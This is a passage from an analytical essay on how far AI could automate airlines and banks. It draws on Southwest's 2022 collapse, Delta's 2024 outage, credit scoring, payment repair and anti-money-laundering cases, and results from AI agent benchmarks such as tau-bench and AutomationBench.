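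The site also failed to promptly process requests from people whose flights Southwest had cancelled from 21 to 23 December, because it was designed for flights from 24 December onwards. The airline reused booking codes, and its system sometimes matched a code to the wrong passenger's name and rejected the refund. Southwest paid many of these passengers only after federal officials audited its records.

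Southwest denied breaking the law. It argued that requests with the wrong details were incomplete, that only a very small percentage of refunds were late, and that staff had spent hundreds of hours matching faulty requests to customers. It agreed to a $140 million penalty to settle the case, with $35 million in cash and the rest as credit for compensating passengers.

None of these faults was difficult to understand. A better programmer could have added an error message in minutes when the system was designed, and a small model reading the rejected requests while it ran would probably have noticed the typing mistakes. But a superintelligence waiting in the background would not have helped, because, as with the orchestra's request, nothing would have alerted it.

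### What would have prevented the collapse

Southwest's review named a lack of winter equipment as one of the main causes, and the airline afterwards bought de-icing trucks, 200 engine covers and more heaters. This equipment would have kept more flights moving in the first two days, and better planning could not have replaced it. But *‘We messed up’ in holiday travel meltdown*, in The Spokesman-Review, notes that other airlines restored service soon after the weather cleared. Many Southwest pilots were travelling as passengers, so the airline had not simply run out of them. Hiring more would have done little good while it could not find the ones it had.

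Better software would have helped more. The company that supplied the crew program developed an upgrade for working through a backlog of broken schedules, evidently without needing a superintelligence, and Southwest planned to install it on 10 February 2023, about seven weeks after the storm began. Murray testified that other airlines had used the same basic product during the storm without trouble, and blamed Southwest's outdated scheduling practices and its patchwork of systems.

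Southwest also had reason to act earlier. In October 2021, storms in Florida caused a similar breakdown, which led to more than 2,000 cancellations and cost $75 million. Murray says the union had been warning managers about crew scheduling since 2014. The union had an interest in blaming managers, and a warning repeated every year is likely to come true eventually. But Jordan himself told reporters in November 2022 that the airline's growth had outpaced its tools.

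Better judgment during the storm could have limited the damage. The reset worked, but Southwest ordered it two days after its schedulers had become overwhelmed. A capable AI might have recognised sooner that the records were beyond repair, or rebuilt them. Southwest had about 10,000 pilots. If it took three minutes to phone a pilot and ask where he was, 100 schedulers would need five hours to call them all, and by then some of the answers would be out of date. A thousand copies of an AI model could do it in half an hour. They would need little more than the ability to hold a conversation. An app that let crews report their position would be even cheaper.

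Simple software written in advance would therefore probably have prevented most of the collapse, as Metacritic Capital would predict. Realising that the airline needed it was harder. Watterson testified that before the storm Southwest had completed 99.1% of its flights that quarter, its best figure for several years, so its ordinary results gave little sign of trouble. The airline would have had to look for weaknesses, for example by simulating a storm that closed Denver and Midway at the same time. A superintelligence could do this well, but not if it were only kept on standby for special cases.

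The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) values Southwest's later investment in its operations centre at $112.4 million, about a tenth of what the breakdown cost. The investment included software to help aircraft and crews recover from disruption. The department credited it with raising Southwest's rank among the ten largest American airlines between 2022 and the first nine months of 2025, from sixth to third for punctuality and from eighth to third for completing flights. In return, the department waived the last $11 million of the cash penalty.

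The improvement in punctuality is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Watterson, Southwest already ranked third for punctuality in January 2023, before most of this work. The 2022 ranking also included the breakdown itself. Another storm as bad as Elliott in the same places would be a better test.

### Delta in July 2024

Southwest flies mostly from point to point, whereas many airlines route passengers through a few hubs. At the 2023 hearing, the committee's chair suggested that flying point to point had made the storm harder to handle (Senator Cantwell's office, 2023). Jordan told investors that the route network needed no structural change, according to Aviation Week's *Southwest Airlines Prepares For Next Winter With New Action Plan*. Delta had a very similar problem the following year even though it relies on hubs, which supports Jordan's view.

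On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Delta cancelled 7,000 flights over five days (Rogelberg, 2024, *The CrowdStrike outage had an outsized impact on Delta, analysts say*). Its crew-tracking system had problems for nearly a week, so the airline could not locate pilots and flight attendants (Flying, *IT Outage Cost Delta Air Lines $500 Million*). Delta was fully back to normal only on 25 July, four days after most other large airlines had nearly recovered (Webster, 2024).

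Delta estimates in a financial filing, which Board Cybersecurity (2024) reproduces, that it lost $380 million in revenue and spent an extra $170 million, but saved $50 million on fuel. The net cost was $500 million.

Both airlines lost track of their crews. Southwest's software kept running, but people could not update it fast enough, while Delta's computers failed. Both airlines took much longer than their rivals to recover from disruptions that the rivals also faced, because they had lost the information they needed to recover.

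A failure like Delta's would be more dangerous for an automated airline. Delta's staff could still talk to passengers, and technicians could go to the broken machines and restart them. If the managers, schedulers and technicians had all been AI systems running on the computers that failed, they would have stopped working too. An automated airline would need to run its superintelligence on separate machines, and a robot or person would have to be able to reach the failed ones.

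### Where an airline's money goes

Metacritic Capital used a chatbot to estimate that of every $100 Southwest takes in, $39 pays for labour that touches the plane and $6 pays for corporate staff. Southwest Airlines (2026) reported labour costs of $12.96 billion in 2025 on revenue of $28.06 billion, or $46 in every $100, which is close to the chatbot's total of $45.

Southwest Airlines' *Form 8-K* (2025) gives a way to estimate the split between the two groups. It announced that the company would cut about 1,750 jobs, or 15% of its corporate positions, and save about $300 million in 2026, or $171,000 per job. At that rate, all 11,700 or so corporate positions would have cost about $2 billion, or $7 in every $100, and the remaining 85% would cost about $6. The cuts included many leadership jobs, which probably pay more than the average, so the true figures may be lower.

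Headcount gives a similar result. In its annual report for 2025, Southwest Airlines counted 72,790 full-time equivalent staff, of whom 12,486 worked outside the union contracts. If each of those 12,486 cost Southwest its average of $178,000 per employee, together they would account for $8 in every $100. Some of them probably supervise airport work, though, so they would not count as office staff.

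Southwest could therefore save only about $2 billion a year, or $14 on a $200 ticket, by replacing all its remaining corporate staff and the 2,629 people in customer and support roles with AI. This assumes that each employee costs $100,000 and the AI costs nothing. The saving would still transform Southwest's finances if no rival made the same saving, because its operating profit in 2025 was only $428 million, or about $3 on the same ticket. If its rivals did the same, most of the $14 would probably go to passengers.

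A 7% fare cut is the kind of modest change Metacritic Capital expected. But it counts only payroll savings, and better decisions could also reduce the airline's other costs and raise its revenue. The 2022 breakdown cost Southwest more than six months of corporate payroll. The airline also spent $5.2 billion on fuel in 2025, so planning that cut that bill by 5% would save about $260 million a year. An airline might gain more from using AI to run its flights better than from using it to reduce its office staff.

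### Pilots, ramp workers and gate staff

About 79% of Southwest's staff work in flight operations, on the ground at airports or in maintenance. A fully automated airline would have to replace them with machines that can load bags on an icy ramp, find a crack in an engine part and calm a frightened passenger. These jobs need constant perception and dexterity, even though few people think of loading bags as intellectual work. Writing better procedures in advance would not remove that need.

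Pilots have the strongest legal protection. American rules require at least two pilots on every flight by an airline like Southwest, and a licensed dispatcher on the ground must share responsibility for each flight. The rules also set a minimum number of cabin crew, based on the number of seats.

Aircraft makers proposed letting one pilot rest during the cruise on long flights while the other flew alone. In 2025, a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Risks cited in the study included the lone pilot falling ill or becoming tired, and having no colleague to catch mistakes. Even if regulators allowed the practice, Southwest would gain little, because its flights are mostly short and already use only two pilots.

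The standard is demanding because airlines fly so often. At 4,000 flights a day, an automatic pilot that failed fatally once in a million flights would crash more than once a year. Autopilots already do much of the routine flying, so the main reason to keep people in the cockpit is to handle rare emergencies. Regulators want evidence that a machine would handle those emergencies correctly before they approve it.

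The law does less to protect gate staff from automation. Southwest has roughly 4,200 customer service agents at airports, and its app now lets passengers pay for checked bags before they arrive. A machine can scan a boarding pass, but agents also do work that is harder to automate, such as helping passengers in wheelchairs, finding volunteers to leave an overbooked flight and deciding whether someone is too drunk to board.

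Union contracts would slow any change. They cover about 84% of Southwest's employees and, under American labour law, generally do not expire. After a certain date, either side can ask to amend them, but the airline has to bargain. The pilots' contract reaches that date in January 2029.

### What airlines have given to AI

Airlines have so far used AI mostly in sales, customer service and planning. In 2025, Southwest improved its chat service, used AI to help reply to customers and tested marketing messages written with generative AI. It reported more sales for its marketing effort but gave no figures. It also kept investing in software for scheduling crews and aircraft, much of which solves mathematical problems like the one above and needs no language model.

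Delta has gone further with prices, where Hortaçsu and colleagues found another large airline making persistent mistakes. In July 2025, Delta's president told investors that AI was helping to set about 3% of its domestic fares and that the company aimed for 20% by the end of the year. He was enthusiastic about the effect on revenue, but Delta hasn't published results, so nobody outside the company can tell how much AI contributed.

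Among airlines, the German group Lufthansa has most clearly linked AI to office job cuts. In September 2025 it announced that it would cut 4,000 jobs by 2030, about 4% of its staff, and gave AI as one of the reasons. Most of the cuts will be in administration. Because this is still a plan, we can't yet know whether the software will do the work as well as the people it replaces.

Southwest's 2025 layoffs are not good evidence either. The company said they were meant to reduce costs and make it more agile, and its filing did not mention AI. That November, it set up a subsidiary in Hyderabad, India, so that its own employees could take over certain business functions from outside suppliers. At the end of 2025, its workforce was 0.5% larger than a year earlier.

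## What banks show

Banks should suit Metacritic Capital's argument better than airlines do, because most of their work is changing records and very little of it is physical. J.P. Morgan processes about $12 trillion of payments a day, according to JPMorganChase's *2026 Company Update* (2026), and software can carry out every step of an ordinary payment. Lending is a harder test, since banks once relied on a person's judgment for each loan.

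### From the branch manager to the credit score

For much of the twentieth century, Americans who wanted a bank loan had to persuade a local manager. The manager might know the applicant's employer and family, which helped. But two managers could disagree about the same person, and some rejected applicants out of prejudice.

In 1958 Bill Fair, an engineer, and Earl Isaac, a mathematician, began selling lenders a statistical alternative. They compared past borrowers who had repaid with those who hadn't, and used the differences to predict whether new applicants would repay. A 1974 law against discrimination in lending made the method more attractive, because a lender could defend a formula more easily than a manager's impression. In 1989 their company introduced the general-purpose FICO score, which spread to mortgages in the 1990s.

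An application for a credit card now typically goes through these steps:

1. Software confirms the applicant's identity and fetches their record from a credit bureau, a company that collects lenders' reports on borrowers.
2. It turns the record into numbers, such as how many payments the applicant has missed and how much of their existing credit they are using.
3. A formula awards points for each number and adds them up.
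4. The software approves applicants above one cutoff, refuses those below another, and may send those in between to a person.
5. If it refuses, it tells the applicant which items counted most against them, because American law requires lenders to give specific reasons.

The points stand for odds of repayment. On a common type of scale, every 20 points doubles the odds. If a score of 600 means 15 people repay for each one who defaults, 620 means 30 and 640 means 60. A lender that earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $6,000 on a default breaks even at 20 to 1, so it would set its cutoff at about 608.

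This is close to what Metacritic Capital describes. Statisticians may spend months on the formula, which then costs almost nothing to run. Upstart, an American company that assesses loan applications for banks and credit unions, has reported that about 90% of the loans made through it needed no human involvement. The figure covers only completed loans, mostly small personal ones, so it excludes applicants who gave up when the software asked for more documents.

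Credit scoring became standard in lending without being especially accurate. *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) compared a widely used score with a machine learning model and found that the score misclassified many borrowers, particularly those with low scores. The model outperformed the score for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor data better. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) also found that scores predict default less reliably for groups that lenders have traditionally underserved.

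Better procedures could correct some of these mistakes without anyone reading the applications. CRA's *Use of Cash Flow Data in Automated Credit Underwriting* (2019) examined six lenders whose highly automated systems used data on money moving in and out of applicants' bank accounts, alongside credit bureau records or in place of them. The data helped predict which loans would go bad. A person with a steady income but no credit history might therefore qualify for a loan they could not have got under the older formula.

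### Where loan officers still matter

Lenders distinguish hard information, which fits into a database, from soft information, such as a banker's impression that a shopkeeper is honest. A credit score uses only hard information. Many banks let loan officers override the score, but they have long been wary of overrides. Compliance Action's *Question & Answer* (1999) advised banks to start an audit if officers overrode 5% of decisions, or even fewer, and to check whether loans approved despite a failing score later went bad.

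Loan officers still exercise discretion even in mortgage lending, where lenders use a lot of software. Research described on a World Bank blog found strong evidence that American mortgage decisions depend partly on which officer handles the application. This finding doesn't show whether the officers improve the decisions.

This is hard to find out because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose officers approve a few applicants with low scores because they know something good about them, and most repay. An algorithm trained on the results could predict that low scorers in general will repay, and approve the ones the officers had sensibly refused.

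*Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) describes a controlled experiment in which a bank paid some of its loan officers according to how much they lent. These officers made 31% more loans, and the loans were 15% larger. The default rate on their loans rose by 24%, although the approved borrowers looked no different on paper. Making 31% more loans with a 24% higher default rate would have meant about 62% more bad loans.

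The officers gave more weight to hard information when they were trying to lend more. This suggests that soft information had previously helped them avoid bad loans that a score alone would not have caught. A bank that trained an AI loan officer to maximise lending could get much the same result, even without a bonus.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found a similar pattern at a lender to small businesses, where an AI model makes a recommendation and an officer decides. Compared with following the model, the officers' decisions added more to profits when the officers collected and used more soft information, and less when their own interests conflicted more with the lender's.

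Millions of people have similar credit card accounts, so a bank can build a formula from their records. Small businesses are harder to judge by formula. A bakery may have only a few years of accounts, written up by its owner. Its future may also depend on whether the owner's daughter wants to take over, which a banker can find out by asking.

Passing on what the banker learns is harder. Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro (2016) studied a bank that used credit scores in its lending to firms. Among firms with the same score, those that applied at branches farther from the office with final approval got less credit. Even with scoring, the bank still had trouble communicating soft information credibly over a distance. An AI system that both interviewed the baker and approved the loan would not need to pass this information on, but it would need enough breadth to judge a bakery.

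Loans to large companies are fewer and vary even more. In early 2026, investors worried that AI would ruin software companies that had borrowed from banks. According to JPMorganChase, Dimon said the bank's staff had reviewed these loans one by one, considering what would happen if each borrower got into trouble. He added that every credit cycle brings a surprise, often in which industry suffers most. A formula trained on past defaults would have little information about a threat the industry had never faced.

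These loans may be a tiny share of a bank's lending decisions, but each can be very large. A $500 million loss on one company equals the loss from 100,000 credit card customers who each default on $5,000. Software can therefore make nearly all of a bank's lending decisions while much of the bank's money still depends on careful thought about individual borrowers.

### Payments that someone has to repair

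Bankers call a payment "straight-through" if it reaches its destination without anyone handling it. Nearly all card payments go straight through. International transfers cause more trouble because they may pass through several banks with different rules. Published estimates of how many go straight through vary widely.

The Asian Banker's *Harnessing the power of data in cross border payments* reports that a large majority of payments are processed without manual work. Holland FinTech reports an average of only 26% for cross-border transfers between accounts, citing a survey by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells products for checking payments. Wise, a money transfer company, cites the Bank for International Settlements as saying that 60% of cross-border payments between businesses need 15 to 20 minutes of manual work.

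Payment speed gives a rough check on estimates of manual work. In October 2024, 90% of payments on Swift, the main messaging network for international transfers, reached the destination bank within an hour, according to FF News' *Swift Cross-Border Payment Processing Speed Stretches Further Ahead of G20 Target* (2024). That would be surprising if staff had to work on most of them along the way, since payments that need manual work usually wait in a queue first. But the figure excludes repairs made before a payment enters the network or after it reaches the destination bank. The higher estimates may be right for some kinds of payment, but they seem too high for payments overall.

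Payments can drop out of automated processing for simple reasons. Swift's *Payment optimisation playbook* mentions missing or unstructured data, which staff have to repair, and rules that send payments above a certain value to a review queue. When a payment goes wrong, the banks involved have to investigate. Swift's *It's time to transform exceptions and investigations* (2025) says this is slow because banks often use free-text messages that staff must interpret.

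Few of these cases need much depth. A program that looks for transfers to countries under sanctions might stop a payment to a hardware shop in Cuba, Missouri. Anyone who reads the whole address can see the mistake. But another payment might include a misspelt company name or an explanation in Portuguese, so the work takes some breadth.

Sorting out failed payments can also cost far more than processing ordinary ones. Finextra's *Curbing the cost of payment failures with straight through processing* quotes an executive who thought a single failed payment could easily cost over $50 to sort out. If an ordinary payment costs 10 cents (an invented figure) and one in twenty fails, failures at $50 each account for about 96% of the total cost. Language models could greatly reduce this cost because they can read free text.

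BNY, an American bank that looks after securities for investors, has started to use AI in this way. Toulon (2026) reports in *AI's impact on operations has been brutally efficient* that the bank gives its "digital employees" their own names, roles and access rights, and that some of them check payment instructions. Human staff train and supervise them. The AI takes over much of the routine work from people by working directly on individual cases, which is closer to Erdil and Barnett's picture than to Metacritic Capital's.

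Share trading has gone further. Dimon recalled that a trade used to take five days and cost 25 cents, and now takes seconds and costs less than a penny. Those seconds cover only the trade itself; in the United States, the buyer's money and the seller's shares still change hands one business day later. Britain, the European Union and Switzerland will cut their delay from two days to one in October 2027. Toulon notes that this will halve the time available for correcting errors. A bank that relies on people to correct them will need more people or faster tools.

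### Fraud, money laundering and trading

Criminals adapt when a bank learns to catch them, whereas a badly typed address doesn't get harder to read once the bank has learned to read it. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so money launderers began to make deposits just below the limit. Congress made this a crime in 1986, and banks started to look for series of smaller deposits. Launderers could then spread the money among more people and more banks.

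A fixed procedure can still work against an opponent who knows it, provided that it includes some chance. Suppose a thief gains *G* if a fraudulent payment goes through and loses *L* if the bank catches it. If the bank thoroughly checks a random share *q* of payments, the thief expects to make

(1 − *q*) × *G* − *q* × *L*

The thief's expected profit is zero when the bank checks a fraction *q* = *G*/(*G* + *L*) of payments at random, where *G* is what the thief gains if the theft succeeds and *L* is what the thief loses if caught. If the thief stands to gain $5,000 or lose $45,000, the bank needs to check 10% of payments. Knowing the bank's procedure wouldn't help the thief make an expected profit.

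But this works only while the checks catch fraud. If thieves learn to imitate customers' voices and half of the checks miss the fraud, the bank has to notice the failure, then either check 20% of payments to get the same protection or find a better check. J.P. Morgan has for years used machine learning to detect fraud, which PYMNTS lists among the bank's roughly 50 largest AI efforts. Models can learn new patterns from recent cases, but someone still has to label enough of those cases as fraud.

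Fraud victims usually complain, so banks can label those transactions as fraud. Money laundering has no victim who will report it, so a useless procedure for detecting it can appear to work.

According to the US Department of Justice, TD Bank's American business left its transaction monitoring system largely unchanged from 2014 to 2022. For about six years the system did not check 92% of transactions by value, worth some $18.3 trillion, and three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts. In October 2024 TD pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties.

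The TD case complicates both sides' arguments. TD barely revised its procedure for years and stayed in business, so it needed constant revision to do the job but not to survive. Staff knew about the gaps and managers wanted to keep costs down, so the problem wasn't a shortage of intelligence. A superintelligence with the same budget and instructions might have left the gaps open too.

Trading is different because the opponents are mostly honest firms looking for the same profits. The finance researchers David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 published ways of predicting which shares would do well. After publication, returns were 58% lower than in the original studies, so a rule that once earned 5% a year would now earn about 2%. Some of that fall came from findings that had been flukes, but much of it probably came from investors who read the research and traded on it.

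A bank can still use simple rules to make steady money from trading, for example by charging a small margin for matching buyers and sellers. But to profit from predicting prices, it has to keep finding things its rivals have missed. That takes as much depth as its rivals have, and access to a superintelligence would raise the depth they all need.

### Rules for models and the people behind them

In 2012, J.P. Morgan's traders in London lost $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts that pay out if borrowers default. The bank had recently changed the model that estimated how much those traders might lose. Staff ran the new model by copying figures between spreadsheets, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risk look smaller. The model was one cause of the loss, but managers had also ignored warnings when the traders exceeded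 their limits.

In April 2026, American supervisors replaced their guidance on how banks should test and control their models. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, says that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The new guidance mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The supervisors also withdrew separate guidance on credit scoring and on models for detecting money laundering.

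FDIC's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still tells banks to make someone accountable for each model, have independent people challenge it, oversee outside suppliers and keep records. But it defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates, which covers a credit score but not software that simply follows rules. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies consider too new.

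Metacritic Capital's automated bank would therefore fall largely outside it, because its everyday software would be too simple to count as a model and its superintelligence would be too novel. The agencies may close this gap, since they plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI. Supervisors can still use general banking law to act against a bank that runs its AI unsafely.

Other rules make particular people answerable. An American bank must name someone to manage daily compliance with money laundering rules, and its board must approve the compliance programme. Neither requirement makes a person examine every payment. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. The score then falls under data protection rules that give people a right to human intervention.

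### Jobs at J.P. Morgan and its rivals

J.P. Morgan's workforce stayed about the same size in 2025, but the mix of jobs changed. Business Today (2026) reports that the bank had 318,512 employees, with 4% fewer in operations, 2% fewer in support and 4% more in jobs that deal with clients or bring in revenue. The bank also plans to open more than 160 branches in 2026. So far it has automated its back offices while hiring more people to talk to customers.

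In May 2025 Lake, who ran JPMorgan's consumer bank, predicted that operations staff would fall by about 10% within five years, and told investors she would bet on a larger fall. Quartr's *JPMorganChase (JPM) Investor Day 2025 summary* adds that the bank expected this business to grow by more than 25% over the same period. Each remaining employee would then handle about 39% more work, which requires productivity to rise by nearly 7% a year. Accounts per operations employee rose by 6% in the following year, so productivity would need to grow only slightly faster to meet the forecast.

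It also implies that nine in ten of those jobs would still exist in 2030. Lake spoke before the AI agents of 2026, and Dimon has since reported much larger cuts in some units. But the bank has not announced anything close to full automation.

Some of the time AI saves hasn't reduced staff numbers. About 150,000 employees use the bank's internal language model tool each week and think it saves them four hours a week, which would equal the work of 15,000 full-time staff, or nearly 5% of the workforce. Dimon told investors that the bank hadn't seen those hours reduce headcount. Employees may overestimate the savings, or use the time for work that previously went undone.

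The bank also spent little on running AI models. In July 2026 its chief financial officer called the cost trivial and expected it to stay that way for the rest of the year, though he forecast faster growth, according to The Next Web's *Dimon says AI already eliminated 30 to 40 percent of jobs*. He wanted to use the right model for each purpose. This fits Metacritic Capital's picture of a bank that uses little machine intelligence, but the bank still relied on the intelligence of more than 300,000 people.

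Cheaper programming has not yet reduced J.P. Morgan's need for programmers either. The bank runs about 6,000 software applications and says it has probably passed the peak of modernising its computer systems. Yet it budgeted for extra technology staff in 2026 because its businesses wanted more new products and features. If AI makes software cheaper to write, a bank may want more of it, as Metacritic Capital expected.

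Other banks have cut more. Toulon reports that six large American banks, including J.P. Morgan, together shed around 15,000 employees while earning $47 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that all six partly credited AI. Executives have a reason to credit AI, since investors like to hear about it. Citigroup, for example, had announced plans for 20,000 job cuts in January 2024, when AI agents could do very little, so AI can't have been the original reason for those cuts.

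J.P. Morgan's annual reports show that its workforce fell from about 260,000 in 2011 to 235,000 in 2015, while the United States added some 10 million jobs. The bank's workforce was equivalent to about 0.20% of all American payroll jobs in 2011 and 0.16% in 2015, and had only returned to 0.20% by 2025. Metacritic Capital also claimed that the bank's share of American employment keeps rising because of software, which these figures don't support.

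Even these percentages overstate the bank's share, because its employees work in 66 countries and it has large offices in India and Britain. Software may have helped the bank grow since 2015 by letting it win customers from banks that can't afford a $20 billion technology budget. But it also opened branches and bought other businesses, including the failed bank First Republic in 2023, and the employment figures alone don't show how much each of these contributed.

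## How AI agents perform when they do corporate work

Airlines and banks still rely on people for most of the work that software can't do, so they offer little evidence of how well AI would do it. Researchers have tested this more directly by putting AI agents to work in simulated companies and a few small real businesses. The reasons agents fail matter as much as their scores. The firm Metacritic Capital describes can manage with little run-time intelligence if better procedures fix the failures, but it needs more, as Erdil and Barnett expect, if only a more capable model fixes them.

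### Customer service

The best-known tests of customer service agents are the tau-bench family. Sierra, which sells such agents, launched the family in 2024. A language model plays a customer with a goal, such as changing a flight. The agent talks to the customer, looks up records and updates the company's database, while following a written policy. It passes if the database is correct at the end.

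When a firm can check answers easily, it can let an agent try several times and keep an attempt that works, as programmers do with automated tests. According to *τ-bench* (2024), customer service needs consistency instead. An agent can't make several attempts at cancelling a passenger's booking and keep the best one. Many passengers also make the same request, and all of them should get the right answer.

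The tests therefore report the chance that every one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over all the tasks. If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. An agent that succeeds in three attempts out of four scores 3/6, or 50%, for two attempts in a row. If the test required only one success in two attempts, the same agent would score 100%.

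The best result on the airline version in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 56% of 50 tasks on a single attempt. A newer model from the same company scored 54% and cost four times as much to run. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that by 2026 frontier models routinely passed more than 80% of the airline tasks. Better models probably explain most of the rise, but Sierra had also corrected some faulty tasks. *J-tau* (2026) reports that the tests still contain tasks with no solution or no single right answer, so even a flawless agent might not score 100%.

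The airline test provides little evidence about how agents handle special cases in the strict sense, because its policy settles every request. An agent that followed such a policy and offered the youth orchestra a travel credit would pass the test.

The banking version is much harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses 698 documents about an invented financial company's products and internal procedures. The agent has to search them during the conversation, and an average task draws on about 19. In March 2026 the best model passed 25.5% of the 97 tasks on one attempt.

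In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects requests for a higher limit while a dispute is pending, but many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them. In another task, the bank's system showed that a dispute was still under review, but when the customer claimed that the bank had approved it, many agents paid out without checking the system.

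Shi and colleagues used language models to sort the failures. They attributed about 23% to inefficient searching or unjustified assumptions about what the customer wanted, about 14.5% to products and policies that affect one another, and about 4% to trusting the customer too much.

Models improved quickly on this test. Sierra later reported a best score of 37.4%, and *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists a best score of 51.3%. Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its main index in September 2026, so the page may not include the newest models.

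Sierra's 37.4% came from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which passed 20.6% of tasks on all four attempts. If the model had a 37.4% chance of passing every task, it would have passed only about 2% of them on all four attempts, so its successes must have been concentrated in certain tasks. A bank could safely give the model those tasks if the bank could recognise them in advance.

Shi and colleagues also tested the agents after giving them exactly the documents they needed. The best model then passed 39.7% of tasks, up from 24.7% when it had to search for the documents itself. Finding the right procedure was therefore part of the problem, but within a few months, better models raised the best score by more than supplying the documents had in March.

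The agents misapplied the company's written rules, which counts against the idea that a firm only has to write its procedures down. But the superintelligence in Metacritic Capital's essay would turn the documents into software, and a program written to check for pending disputes before raising a credit limit would do so every time. A fairer test of the essay would have a strong model write that software first, then measure how well a weaker agent does with it.

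### Work across several programs

Much office work involves moving information between programs. Zapier, which sells software for automating this, built a test of how well AI models do it. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) reported in April that the best models scored below 10%.

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a typical task. The agent has to mark a sale to Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. Three customers have Meridian in their names. Spreadsheets list two exchange rates and two categories for this customer, and only the newer entries are correct. The policy on whom to notify is in an email. A related account has an urgent complaint open, so the support team needs to know about the sale too. The agent can't ask questions, and it fails if it misses anything or emails the wrong team.

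By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 41.6% of the tasks without breaking a rule, according to Artificial Analysis. In Zapier's latest results, the best scores by department range from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations. These gains probably came mostly from better models, since the simulated companies' procedures are part of the test.

The department whose work is hardest for agents has also changed. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that agents' completion rate for finance work was about half their rate for support and operations work. In Zapier's latest results, the best model completes 65% of finance tasks but 46% of support tasks. The two measures differ, but the reversal suggests that next year's agents may be able to do a department's work even if today's can't.

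An individual model's performance also varies between tasks. In another test of company work, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-5.5 first of 28 models for customer service and 20th for tasks in Teams, Microsoft's workplace messaging program. A firm that chose its model by overall score could get one that does poorly at some departments' work.

The best agents now lose more marks for breaking rules than for leaving work unfinished. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* gives partial credit for each task but no credit if the agent breaks a rule. Google's Gemini 4 Neon completed 94% of the objectives but scored 79.3%, losing about 6 points to unfinished work and 15 to broken rules. Software could prevent some of these violations, such as by blocking messages to a team that the policy excludes.

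In one respect, the test exaggerates how much run-time intelligence a company needs, because the agent starts every task like a new employee and has to discover how the company works. A real company could work out once whom to notify about a large sale, add a rule, and reuse it for years.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of connecting an AI agent to a company's software. The comparison used 729 tasks on three platforms, which handle IT support, software development, and business records such as orders and accounts. One type of agent clicked through web pages as a person would, another chose from a fixed catalogue of operations, and a third wrote its own short programs at a command line.

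Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working at a command line, was the best value, completing 77.5% of tasks at about $0.09 per task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using web pages, had the highest success rate, 79.9%, at $3.97 per task. The more expensive setup would be worth its price only if a failure cost the company more than about $160. If a failure costs $20 to fix (a hypothetical figure), the cheaper setup costs an average of $4.59 per task, including $4.50 for fixing failures.

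How the agents were connected mattered far more than which model they used. The four models succeeded on 73% to 79% of tasks at a command line, but on only 33% to 39% with the fixed catalogue of operations. When asked to order an iPad, one agent using the catalogue found the product but had no operation for ordering it, so it filed a support ticket instead. The command-line agent ran into several errors on the same task, but it tried other methods and placed the order.

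A catalogue of operations resembles a set of procedures. This one failed because its writers had not anticipated every task, as the critics of Metacritic Capital would predict. But the researchers used free catalogues written by other people, and a superintelligence would write better ones. A catalogue's design seems to matter more than its size. Agents completed more than half of the tasks on the platform whose catalogue had seven flexible operations, but less than a fifth on the one with 83 narrow operations.

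Agents did worse at finding out what had gone wrong. In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis tested models on diagnosing failures in complex computer systems, and the best model identified the causes 47% of the time. Diagnosis is closer to the work that Metacritic Capital would leave to a superintelligence. The models tested were far from superintelligent, and stronger models have appeared since.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

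An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9% per step, the figure rises to 95%, so a small improvement on each step can make an unreliable agent useful.

Checking can have the same effect. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on a step with probability *e*, a check catches a share *c* of mistakes, and the agent repeats the step whenever the check finds one. The chance that a mistake remains is then

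*e*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ec*)

If *e* is 1% and *c* is 90%, this comes to about 0.1%. A check that catches nine in ten mistakes reduces the remaining mistakes as much as using a model that makes a tenth as many.

Procedures can help by reducing the number of steps that depend on the model. The table compares these remedies, assuming that mistakes are independent and that any one mistake makes the task fail.

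| Arrangement for a 50-step task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Model is 99% reliable, no checks | 61% |
| Model is 99.9% reliable, no checks | 95% |
| Model is 99% reliable, checks catch 90% of mistakes | 95% |
| Model is 99% reliable, checks catch 25% of mistakes | 69% |
| Code does 40 steps perfectly, 99% reliable model does 10 | 90% |

On this arithmetic, a firm can choose between a better model, better checks and more code. Metacritic Capital would choose code where possible, and the table shows that this is reasonable even when the model costs nothing to run.

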